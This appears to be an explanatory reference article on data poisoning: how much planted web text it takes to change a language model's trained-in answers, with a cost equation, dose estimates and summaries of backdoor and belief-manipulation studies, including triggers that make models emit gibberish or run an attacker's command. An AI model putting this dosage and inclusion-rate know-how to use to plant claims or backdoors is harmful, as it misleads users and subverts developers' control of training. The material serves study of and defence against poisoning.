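# What it costs to change a language model's answer by publishing text for crawlers

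## How a web page becomes part of a model's answer, and where the costs arise

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that comes mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. A firm that wants chatbots to recommend its product can therefore publish pages about it and hope that the next model learns from them. A government can do the same to spread its version of events. Text published for this purpose is planted text. Security researchers call the practice data poisoning when an attacker does it, but the method is the same when a marketing department does it.

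The cost of planting text depends heavily on how much of it never reaches the model. Suppose a small manufacturer publishes a 600-word page on a new website, claiming that its camping stove, the Tarnwick 3, is the most reliable in high wind. The manufacturer hopes that in a year or so, a chatbot will recommend the Tarnwick 3 to somebody who asks which stove to take up a mountain.

### From the website to the snapshot

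First, a crawler has to find the page. A crawler is a program that visits web addresses, saves their contents and follows the links to other addresses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs one called GPTBot to collect pages that may be used in training. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, runs ClaudeBot for the same purpose. A site owner can block either with robots.txt, a small file of instructions for crawlers, and on 30 October 2026 Anthropic also began to honour a general signal that means "no AI training". The stove maker wants its page to be crawled, so these controls don't affect it.

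Most open research on training data relies on a different crawler, run by the non-profit Common Crawl. About once a month, Common Crawl publishes a snapshot, a dated copy of about two billion web pages. The October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion. According to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026), the crawler ran from 7 to 20 August and collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (a host is one website address, such as news.example.com). That is about 53 pages per host. About 0.7 billion of the page addresses, or one in three, were new to Common Crawl.

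Each snapshot includes many new pages, and the Tarnwick page could be among them. But a typical site contributes few new pages, and a page that the crawler misses in those two weeks can't be included until a later snapshot. The first big unknown in the cost is which pages the crawler chooses.

### From the snapshot to the training set

The snapshot stores each page as raw HTML, the code a browser uses to display the page. Someone has to remove the menus, buttons and layout and keep the prose. Common Crawl offers its own plain-text version, which for August is 5.84 tebibytes compressed, compared with 84.78 for the raw files. Many developers instead run their own extraction software on the raw files.

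Some kinds of publishing are not worth paying for because their text is lost at the extraction stage. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) traced two kinds of planted text, reader comments and automated advertisements. They used saved copies of pages and private test sites, and posted nothing on real ones. Comments are usually in the HTML and usually survive extraction. Advertisements mostly load through a script after a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts. The team found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the saved pages. The stove maker could therefore spend heavily on banner ads without adding anything to a training set, a problem it would not have with an ordinary page of prose.

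Filtering programs then discard pages that look too short, too repetitive or not in the target language. They also discard pages to which a small classifier gives a low quality score. Deduplication removes copies, so a hundred postings of the same 600 words may count as one. How much text survives these steps varies greatly with the kind of page.

A page that survives cleaning enters a pool from which developers select training text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented a complete model from raw web text to finished assistant, which commercial developers rarely do. Their cleaned pool held 9 trillion tokens, the units in which a model reads text, each about three quarters of an English word. They drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from the pool, repeating some of the documents that scored well for quality. The Tarnwick page could therefore reach the pool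 but be left out of the mix, or appear in the mix several times.

### Pretraining, and what comes after it

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that make it up) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. If the text is "the most reliable stove in high wind is the Tarnwick", the adjustment makes "Tarnwick" slightly more probable after the words before it. Six hundred words come to about 800 tokens, or roughly one in every 7.4 billion tokens in a training mix the size of Olmo 3's. Anyone seriously trying to change a model's answers this way therefore thinks in terms of a dose, which is the amount of planted text in the training set, counted in documents, in tokens or as a share of all tokens.

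Post-training turns a pretrained model, which simply continues text, into an assistant. The Olmo 3 team trained its model first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to favour the better of two answers (preference tuning), and then on tasks with a reward for good results (reinforcement learning). These stages took about 9 of the 56 days the team spent on its 32-billion-parameter model. Post-training can mask much of the planted text's effect, even if none of its data mentions a camping stove.

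Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on web text in which up to 0.1% of the tokens came from planted text favouring one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences that were identical except that the two names were swapped, and counted how often a model gave the higher probability to the sentence favouring the same rival as the planted text. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planting 0.1% of the tokens raised that figure from 52.5% to 71.5%. After supervised fine-tuning it fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model that had seen no planted text. That gap may be noise, because the test used only 20 held-out pairs for each of three rivalries. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning.

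*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) had reported a more worrying result at the same dose, with planted preferences showing up consistently in models of up to 7 billion parameters after both fine-tuning and preference tuning. Both teams wrote the planted text as dialogues, so the format probably does not explain the disagreement. Their post-training recipes differed, which is one possible explanation. For the stove maker, this means a page can get into training and still have little effect on the product people use.

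### Answers from training and answers from search

When the hiker asks about stoves, the chatbot can answer from what training left in its parameters (a trained-in answer), or it can search the web, read some of the results and answer from those (a searched answer). The companies use separate crawlers for training and search. OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot and Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot serve search, while ChatGPT-User and Claude-User fetch pages live when a user's question calls for them. But OpenAI says that one visit may serve both training and search if the site allows both.

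When a model searches the web to answer a question, a page can influence the answer as soon as the search engine lists it, and stops doing so when it drops out of the results. A page used as training data can't influence answers until a new model is trained on it and released, but the influence then lasts for as long as people use that model, even if the page has been taken down.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations donated by 613 users. ChatGPT searched the web in 42,273 of 690,754 exchanges, or about 6%. The shares for Claude, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek (from the Chinese company of that name) work out to about 3%, 6% and 5%. The share rose on all four services over the period covered, so these figures understate how often they search now. The researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a current model from each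 company. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%, with the other two in between. One chatbot may therefore answer a question about stoves using text that the stove maker planted in its training data, while another answers the same question using today's search results.

How often a model searches also depends on the subject. Travel questions triggered searches more often than health questions did. For anything recent, models rely almost entirely on search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that switching search off raised error rates on fresh news questions by 31 to 46 percentage points. Fresh news is an extreme case because no training set could have contained it, but the same is true of a stove that went on sale last month.

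Trained-in knowledge still matters when a chatbot searches. In the study by Amani and colleagues, at least 15% to 20% of the claims in searched answers had no support in any page the search returned, and those claims most likely came from training. But training and search need separate explanations, and the costs discussed here are those of changing trained-in answers.

### Triggers, shifts and flips

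Much of the alarm about planted text comes from experiments with backdoors, which are behaviours that stay hidden until a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish after such a phrase. Anthropic, which took part in that work, cautions that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

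The stove maker wants to influence the answer given to everybody who asks about stoves. A backdoor wouldn't do this, because it works only when the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase, which customers don't type. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack. Three of their four attacks needed a trigger, while the fourth, which they call belief manipulation, made a model favour one product or one false fact whoever was asking. An untriggered attack is likely to cost more, because a claim about the best stove has to compete with every other page about stoves, whereas a made-up trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents.

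Studies also differ in what they count as success. It can mean a shift, which is a measurable change in the probability of an answer, or a flip, which is a change in the answer the model normally gives. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) measures both by subtracting the log probability of the false answer from that of the true one. Any change in this difference is a shift. If the difference goes from positive to negative, the model has come to prefer the false answer, which is a flip.

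Planted text can cause a large shift in a model's probabilities without changing its most likely answer. In an invented example, a model gives a rival stove a probability of 0.60 and the Tarnwick 3 a probability of 0.30, a difference in natural logarithms of 0.69. If planted text moves these to 0.50 and 0.40, the difference falls to 0.22, but the rival is still the most likely answer. If it moves them to 0.40 and 0.45, the difference is −0.12 and the Tarnwick 3 becomes the most likely answer.

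Churina and colleagues found that models tended to hold a steady preference through long stretches of training, then switch suddenly to the false answer. If that holds generally, a buyer of planted text could pay for a long time and see no change in the answers. But the study tested only a narrow setting, in which finished models of up to 7 billion parameters were trained further on nothing but true and false statements about 52 items. With 10% of the statements false, the models preferred the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases; with 90% or more false, they preferred it in over 55%. No one planting text on the open web gets close to these shares of false statements.

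The sentence-pair scores from Graf and colleagues fall somewhere between flips and shifts, but are safer to read as shifts. Each comparison has a winner, as a flip would, but the researchers supplied the sentences, and a model answering freely might name neither company.

### The cost equation

The costs along this route fit into one line:

total cost = F + (n / p) × c

Here n is the number of planted documents the training set must contain to produce the desired effect, and the inclusion rate p is the chance that a published page ends up in that set. Writing and hosting one page costs c, and F is the total of fixed costs such as domain names, links from other sites and staff. If the stove maker needs n = 250 documents and p is 1%, it must publish 250 / 0.01, or 25,000, pages.

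Graf and colleagues also divide n by p. For comments, they estimate p by multiplying the probabilities that a page has a comment section, that the extraction software keeps the comment, and that the page passes the filters. The result is 0.13%, so someone would have to try around 190,000 pages. That figure does not apply to the Tarnwick website. The largest loss in their estimate comes from the 96.6% of pages on which they detected no comment system, and a website's owner does not need one. However, they sampled pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and it might not fetch a new website.

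The equation also gives an average, which can mislead because pages are not always included independently. If every page had its own independent 1% chance, 25,000 pages would yield between about 220 and 280 documents in 19 cases out of 20. But crawlers treat a host as a unit, and some filters block whole sites. If all 25,000 pages are on one new host that has a 1% chance of a visit, the usual yield is zero. Spreading the pages over more hosts, or earning links to them, makes the yield more predictable but adds to F. F and p are therefore not really independent, since part of the fixed cost goes toward raising the inclusion rate.

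The best-known quantity in the equation is c, because text and hosting have market prices. The other two, p and n, are far less certain. If p were 0.1% instead of 1%, the 25,000 pages would become 250,000. The range for n is wider still. Zhang and colleagues used a dose of 0.1% for untriggered influence. In Olmo 3's training mix, that would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents at the 250-document experiment's average of 1,680 tokens each. Nobody has shown that so much is necessary, and Graf and colleagues still saw a shift before post-training at a hundredth of that share. But even a hundredth would be about 35,000 documents, which would require publishing 3.5 million pages if p is 1%.

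## How much planted text must reach the training set

The maker of the Tarnwick 3 can measure its planted text as a number of tokens or as a share of all the training text. The choice matters only when comparing training sets of different sizes. If the effect depends on the number of tokens, the pages that changed the answer of last year's model should also change the answer of a model trained on ten times as much text. If it depends on the share, the maker needs ten times as many pages to get the same effect.

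The share of the training set that is planted text is a natural measure when the concern is general damage to a model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the harm to a model's prediction of clean text grows roughly as a power of that share. Changing one particular answer is a different problem, and the published experiments on it seem at first to contradict each other.

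### The 250-document result

The evidence that planted text works by number of documents, rather than by share of the training set, comes mostly from Souly and colleagues. They pretrained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of compute. For the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each set and ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

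Each planted document opened like an ordinary one, then contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is how improbable a text looks to a language model. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 documents, the rise passed 200 at every model size, while with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the result hardly changed even though the planted share fell more than twentyfold.

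Two further tests gave similar results. The team took a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. How often the switch worked depended on the number of planted samples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the text. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to make the same switch. It took between 50 and 90 planted examples to push the success rate above 80%, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

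So much extra clean text probably makes so little difference because none of it contains the trigger. A training step on a page about gardening, for example, is unlikely to undo what the model learned about a phrase that occurs only in the planted documents. Still, further training of the German-switching model on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor.

The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment were mainly meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, though people now often quote the figure as the number of web pages it takes to change what a chatbot states as fact. Souly and colleagues say they left open whether more complex behaviours need more planted text and whether the effect outlasts realistic post-training.

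Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested a more complex behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that operate a computer, and planted text meant to make them run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. After full post-training, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three sizes, even with 32 attempts per prompt. With 50,000 documents and one of the two triggers studied, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. The number of planted documents doesn't explain this pattern, since it was the same for all three models, and neither does their share of the training set, which fell from 0.07% to 0.01% as model size increased. Each rate comes from a single run, and three runs of the largest model with more planted text ranged from 3.8% to 20%, so chance may explain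 much of the pattern. Chance is less likely to explain why 250 documents had no effect, since that result was the same at every size.

### Claims that need no trigger

The stove maker's problem is closer to Zhang and colleagues' fourth attack, which tried to change a model's answer for everyone. They drew up 50 product comparisons, such as HP printers against Epson printers, and 50 factual ones. They chose which product to favour at random, but always favoured the false side of a factual comparison, for instance that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with answers for each comparison. They put 40 into the planted dialogues and kept 10 for testing.

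The researchers then pretrained models at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them from planted text. The resulting bias persisted through post-training for both products and facts. Models preferred the favoured side more often, but by no more than 25 percentage points, so planted text at this proportion did not decide every comparison.

This experiment can't show whether the effect depends on the number of planted tokens or on their share of the corpus, because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens and the same 100 million planted ones. It does allow a better estimate of the amount of planted text per claim. The number of models the team planned to release implies that one model at each size was trained on all 100 comparisons. If so, each comparison received about 1 million planted tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus (this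 reference's own arithmetic, assuming an even split). The familiar figure of 0.1% would then overstate the amount of planted text behind any one claim a hundredfold.

Zhang and colleagues tested smaller amounts of planted text only for the attack that makes a model output gibberish when it sees a trigger. The attack clearly persisted through post-training when planted text made up at least 0.001% of their corpus, or 1 million tokens, but not clearly at the next lower amount, 100,000 tokens. In the other team's experiments, 100 documents (168,000 tokens) failed and 250 documents (420,000 tokens) succeeded. Although the planted documents and the training differed, both teams' results are compatible with a minimum of a few hundred thousand tokens for that one behaviour.

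### Equal amounts in models of different sizes

Graf and colleagues provide the best evidence on untriggered claims planted in different amounts. They pretrained models at five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. To the rivalries between car makers and between aircraft makers, they added a third, Pfizer over Moderna. For each rivalry they wrote 60 short questions with answers and planted 40. They trained separate models with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the training data.

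Larger models are trained on more text, so the same share of planted text means more planted tokens. The 15 results can therefore be sorted by number of planted tokens. We calculated the token figures below using the rule of 40 tokens per parameter. The effects come from the study and are given in percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

| Planted tokens | Parameters | Share | Effect in base model | Effect after fine-tuning |
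|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65M | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150M | 0.001% | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 104,000 | 260M | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709M | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150M | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.0 million | 260M | 0.01% | +15.1 | +2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
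| 2.8 million | 709M | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3B | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 6.0 million | 150M | 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 10.4 million | 260M | 0.1% | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 28.4 million | 709M | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 52.0 million | 1.3B | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the base models, the effect rises almost continuously with the number of planted tokens and then levels off. The smallest model at a 0.01% share of planted text and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% trained on nearly the same number of planted tokens, 260,000 and 284,000, and the effects were 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those amounts, the effects were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The worst match is between the 1.3-billion model at 520,000 tokens and the 150-million model at 600,000, with effects of 11.2 and 16.0 points. Share alone predicts the effect much less well, since at 0.001% the effect ranges from 3.0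 to 11.2 points depending on model size.

This supports the view that the number of planted examples matters, rather than their share of the training text. However, the test set is small, so differences of a few points may be chance, and the steady climb over 15 models is better evidence than a comparison of any two. Model size and training text also grow together in this experiment. A larger model may learn more from each planted example, which could offset the dilution by extra clean text. This hardly matters to a buyer of planted text as long as developers keep model size and training text in proportion.

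Returns also diminish quickly. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the first 520,000 tokens added 11.2 points, and raising the dose a hundredfold added only 7.8 more. Repetition may be part of the reason. Forty texts of roughly 50 tokens each come to about 2,000 tokens, so by this reference's estimate the model at the highest dose was trained on each text about 26,000 times. More varied text might have had a larger effect. On the open web, deduplication would have removed many copies.

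The counts in the table are ambiguous because documents differ in length. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment were long, and the same number of tokens would fill more than 8,000 texts of 50 tokens each. Tokens are the safer unit for comparing experiments, though nobody has shown that one long page has the same effect as thirty short ones with the same total number of tokens.

### What post-training leaves

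The effect in the last column of the table does not rise with the number of planted tokens. The 709-million-parameter model was trained on 28.4 million planted tokens and ended 0.9 points above the same model trained without them. The smallest model was trained on 26,000, about a thousandth as many, and ended 1.8 points above its clean counterpart. At 1.3 billion parameters, the three doses produced differences of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points, so a hundredfold increase in planted text produced no measurable gain.

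After fine-tuning, model size mattered more than the share of planted text. At a share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the base effect, the next two kept roughly a quarter, and the two largest kept 4% and 14%. Graf and colleagues also planted the same kind of material as plain text, without speaker labels. It moved the base models just as much, but after fine-tuning the effect at the two largest sizes was essentially zero (+0.1 and −0.3 points). This is discouraging for the Tarnwick 3, because a manufacturer's page of prose is closer to that plain text than to a labelled dialogue.

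Experiments disagree on whether post-training protects large models. Zhang and colleagues, whose planted preferences lasted through post-training, found no clear trend with model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. With a planted share of 0.1% and the more effective of their triggers, the success rate after all post-training was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so only model size varied, while the amount of planted text stayed the same by both count and share.

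One plausible explanation is that post-training mostly removes the behaviours it happens to address. Ordinary fine-tuning data never contains the trigger phrase, so nothing there corrects the response to it. Questions that compare two brands are much closer to what an assistant is trained on, and a general habit of giving balanced answers would weaken a planted preference. Souly and colleagues took models with the German-switching backdoor and trained them to answer in English even when the question was in German. Between 50 and 100 such examples sharply weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training nearly eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But those examples directly targeted the planted behaviour. No developer is likely to write fine-tuning examples about one camping stove, and it is not yet known whether a general habit of balance is enough to counter a planted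 claim about it.

The results suggest that shifting a base model's answer takes roughly hundreds of thousands of tokens of planted text. No comparable figure exists for a finished assistant. Only one team has varied the amount of planted text in pretraining for a claim without a trigger. After fine-tuning, more text still strengthened the effect in the two smallest models but made no consistent difference in the three larger ones. The only team to report a consistent lasting effect tested just one amount of text.

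### Shares too small to teach anything

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, seem to contradict the count outright. They mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text, giving each person a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. After training a model on this text, they gave it the start of a sentence about one of these people and checked whether it could supply the missing detail.

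The models recalled almost nothing from the biographies until the biographies' share of the training text passed a threshold. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on a mix with 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing when they made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy at a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

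To test whether the models only needed more exposures, the team trained them for longer, with the share held at 20%. The smaller model trained 16 times as long, on 512 billion tokens, and the larger one four times as long. This meant the smaller model was trained on each five-sentence biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times. Accuracy stayed near zero, which suggests that the number of exposures is not all that matters.

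The explanation that Gu and colleagues give is about limited space. A model can store only so much, and training pushes it to store whatever reduces its prediction errors most. Suppose a model with capacity M has an average error on web text of

C + A × M^(−α)

where C is the error that no model can avoid, and A and α are positive constants. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then reduces the error by α × A × M^(−α−1). Spent on a fact instead, the same unit reduces the error roughly in proportion to how often the fact comes up. The fact is worth storing only if its frequency exceeds the gain available from web text. This gives a threshold frequency f* that falls as models grow:

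f* is proportional to 1 / M^(α+1)

A larger model has already made the easy gains from web text, so rarer facts become worth storing. The team predicted an exponent of 1.28 from how web-text error fell with model size, and their biographies gave 1.15. Real models behave similarly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could answer questions about more obscure subjects. Wikipedia page views served as a proxy for how often a subject appears in training text.

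### Where the count holds and where the share does

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the threshold applies to each fact separately. The biographies made up 20% of the text, but there were 320,000 of them, so each accounted for only about 0.00006%. The stove maker would use all its planted text for one claim. By this reference's calculation, the smallest dose in the brand experiments, 0.001% of the text for a single rivalry, is about ten times the frequency at which a model of similar size began to learn biographies. Those experiments may therefore have stayed above the threshold.

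Gu and colleagues confirmed that dividing the same share of the training data among fewer facts helps. When they discarded half of the 1.28 million biographies and gave the rest the whole share, accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, accuracy was still near zero.

In their data, when biographies made up more than 40% of the mix, halving that share doubled the training time needed to reach a given accuracy, so the model needed the same number of exposures either way. Below 40%, the required time grew exponentially or faster as the share shrank, and the number of exposures was no longer a useful guide.

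A reasonable reading of both literatures, though neither team puts it this way, is that planted text has to clear two bars:

tokens needed ≈ the larger of N and f* × D

Here N is the minimum amount of planted text a model must train on to learn the claim at all, f* is the threshold frequency, and D is the size of the training set in tokens. When f* × D is smaller than N, the buyer needs to plant only N, and adding clean text to the training set doesn't raise the cost. When f* × D is larger, planted text must make up a fraction f* of the training set, so the cost rises with D.

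How f* × D, the required number of planted tokens, changes as models get bigger depends on how much text developers train them on. If D grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the threshold f* falls slightly faster than the text grows. With the measured exponent of 1.15, going from 600 million to 13 billion parameters would lower the required number of tokens by a little over a third (again this reference's own arithmetic). In an experiment like the one with 250 documents, a share threshold of this kind would look very much like a constant count.

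Commercial developers no longer keep training text in that proportion to parameters. The brand experiments used 40 tokens per parameter and the gibberish experiments mostly used 20, while Olmo 3's training mix comes to well over 150 for its 32-billion-parameter model. If developers add text without adding parameters, the threshold f* stays the same while the amount of training text, D, grows, so a buyer below the threshold has to plant proportionally more. There is little direct evidence on this. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of training text fourfold at a fixed model size and saw little change, but that whole range could easily lie above the threshold.

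The random facts in the biographies are also an easy case because no web page disputes them. Web pages do disagree about the best stove, and the amount of existing text on a subject also changes N. For triggered behaviour, clean text can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model had written the lists under instructions to answer in German, in response to prompts that all contained the name Michael. These lists alone had no effect. When the team added 100,000 clean lists from prompts without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when Michael came up.

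The contrast with the clean lists let the model associate the habit with the name. When the planted prompts didn't include the name, the effect disappeared. The model still needed a minimum number of planted examples. In a related test with the same total amount of training, 600 worked and 100 barely did. An ordinary claim about a stove has no trigger that clean text could make more distinct. This is another reason to distrust any dose taken from a trigger experiment, even one where the count predicts the effect perfectly.

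### In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens

Suppose a developer trains its next model on 15 trillion tokens, about two and a half times Olmo 3's mix. If the effect depends on the amount of planted text rather than its share of the training set, shifting the base model should still take on the order of 420,000 tokens, the amount used in the gibberish experiment. This estimate rests on the brand experiments, which found shifts of about 10 points at similar amounts. At 800 tokens a page, the manufacturer would need about 525 pages about the Tarnwick 3 in the training set.

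If the effect depends on the planted text's share of the training data, and the required share is 0.001%, the lowest that Graf and colleagues tested, the manufacturer needs 150 million tokens of planted text. That is about 360 times as much, or 187,500 pages. The required share could be lower, since 0.001% still had an effect.

The evidence from base models leans towards the smaller number, but it comes from models of at most 1.3 billion parameters for brand preferences and 13 billion for gibberish, and from training sets at least 57 times smaller than this one. Neither number is the amount of text needed to change an answer in the finished chatbot, where the largest models in the brand experiments kept at most two or three points of the shift.

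## How the amount needed grows with what is already written

The estimate of 525 pages for the Tarnwick 3 doesn't account for how much other people have written about camping stoves. It is based on experiments that varied the amount of planted text but not the amount of competing text, which differs greatly between the claims a manufacturer might want to spread.

A claim about the Tarnwick 3 itself, such as its weight, has no competing text, because nobody else has written about the stove. A claim about its manufacturer, a small firm, would compete with a few dozen web pages. A famous stove brand that wanted models to prefer it to an equally famous rival would have to compete with thousands of reviews. The false claim that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain would compete with every physics textbook that covers the subject.

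The manufacturer is in an awkward position because the hiker's question, "Which stove should I take up a mountain?", already has plenty of answers, and none of them mentions the new Tarnwick 3. A question about the product itself, such as "How heavy is the Tarnwick 3?", has no existing answer.

### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which so little has been written that a few pages dominate. The term comes from research on search engines, which may have only bad pages to show for an unusual query. Something similar happens in training. If only the manufacturer's pages mention the Tarnwick 3's weight, no other page trains the model to predict a different figure.

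If ten pages exist about a small firm and the firm publishes ten more, it will have written half the pages a model can learn from about it. On a subject with 200,000 pages, ten more would make up only 0.005% of the total.

When nothing has been written about a subject, a new claim has no competing text, but it still has to appear often enough in the training data for a model to learn it. Nothing else had been written about the invented people in Gu and colleagues' biographies, yet the models learned almost nothing about them when the biographies made up too small a share of the training data.

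Those models had no search engine, so anything they got right came from training. Demonstrations with live chatbots are harder to interpret. If somebody invents a disease, publishes a page about it and finds a chatbot repeating the page a few days later, the chatbot almost certainly found the page by searching, so the result doesn't show how much text is needed to change an answer through training.

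Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to the stove maker's situation in *Believe It or Not*. They further trained finished models on generated documents that all supported one false claim. Some claims concerned events after the models' original training data ended, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025. Nothing in the original data contradicted these claims, and the models readily adopted them, again without searching.

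But the models often tended towards the false version even before this training. The researchers had picked surprising real events and reversed them, so the false version was the more natural guess. A claim that the Tarnwick 3 weighs 90 grams would have the same advantage, unlike a claim that it weighs nine grams.

### How many mentions a model needs

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter predecessor of Olmo 3, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The model's training text is public, so it is possible to count how often each fact appears in it. For each fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, the study counted the training documents that contained both names. Each tenfold increase in that count raised the chance of a correct answer by about the same amount (the correlation between that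 chance and the logarithm of the count was 0.93).

The team then looked for the cut-off that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In English this was 108 documents, which looks more like a minimum than a number that guarantees recall. By this reference's own calculation, the model failed on about 200 facts that appeared in 108 documents or more, and recalled only seven that appeared in fewer. The cut-off sorted 82% of the English facts correctly, but the model recalled roughly 80% of them, so guessing "recalled" every time would have done nearly as well.

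In the other languages, the best cut-off ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic. The cut-offs for Japanese and Chinese were 352 and 502, and nearly all the errors in those two languages were facts that the model recalled despite few mentions. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to knowledge carried over from English, chiefly for facts that involve names. A manufacturer that publishes only in English may therefore have some effect on answers in other languages at no extra cost.

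Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, set a higher bar than recall. Inside a model, each name corresponds to a long list of numbers, or vector. For some relations, such as country to capital, one formula turns the vector of any subject into the vector of the right answer:

answer ≈ W × subject + b

W is a fixed grid of numbers and b is a fixed vector, both estimated from eight examples. The team considered a relation well encoded if they could use the formula to change the model's answers on purpose more than 90% of the time, for example by making it name the guitar instead of the trumpet as Miles Davis's instrument.

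OLMo-7B reached that level for relations whose subjects and answers appeared together at least 1,000 times on average. GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, needed about 2,000 joint appearances, and OLMo-1B, with 1 billion parameters, needed about 4,000. It made no difference whether the appearances came early or late in training. Larger models seem to need fewer appearances, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

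These figures are averages over whole relations, so they don't give the amount of text needed for a single claim. A model would probably learn about a new stove more easily because it has already learned how products relate to their makers and weights. Models can also recall facts without this kind of encoding. For example, stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, but OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five worked examples in the prompt.

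The first few mentions appear to matter most. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that named both halves of a fact. They then fitted a curve for the chance that a model picks the right answer from a list after x such sentences:

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

A larger α means a model learns more from each mention. The best of the eight models, which had 360 million parameters, had an α of 0.12. At that value, the curve gives a 12% chance of a correct answer with no mentions, 34% with 10, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000 (this reference's own arithmetic). The first 10 mentions add 22 percentage points, and the next 990 add only 28. However, the curve understates the model's accuracy on common facts. The model was right on 85% of facts with at least 1,024 mentions, compared with 33% of the rest.

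None of these three teams planted anything, and facts that appear often may also be easier to guess. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, was trained further on 40 false facts. The model treated them as true 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. The rate had nearly stopped rising by 100 documents, when most of the answers were still unchanged.

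### Vaccines and other crowded subjects

By contrast, a great deal has already been written about medicine. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 medical topics in The Pile, a public collection of training text, with 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, The Pile contained more than 14 million mentions of these topics, an average of about 233,000 each. The number varies widely by topic, since depression and strokes come up far more often than particular drugs.

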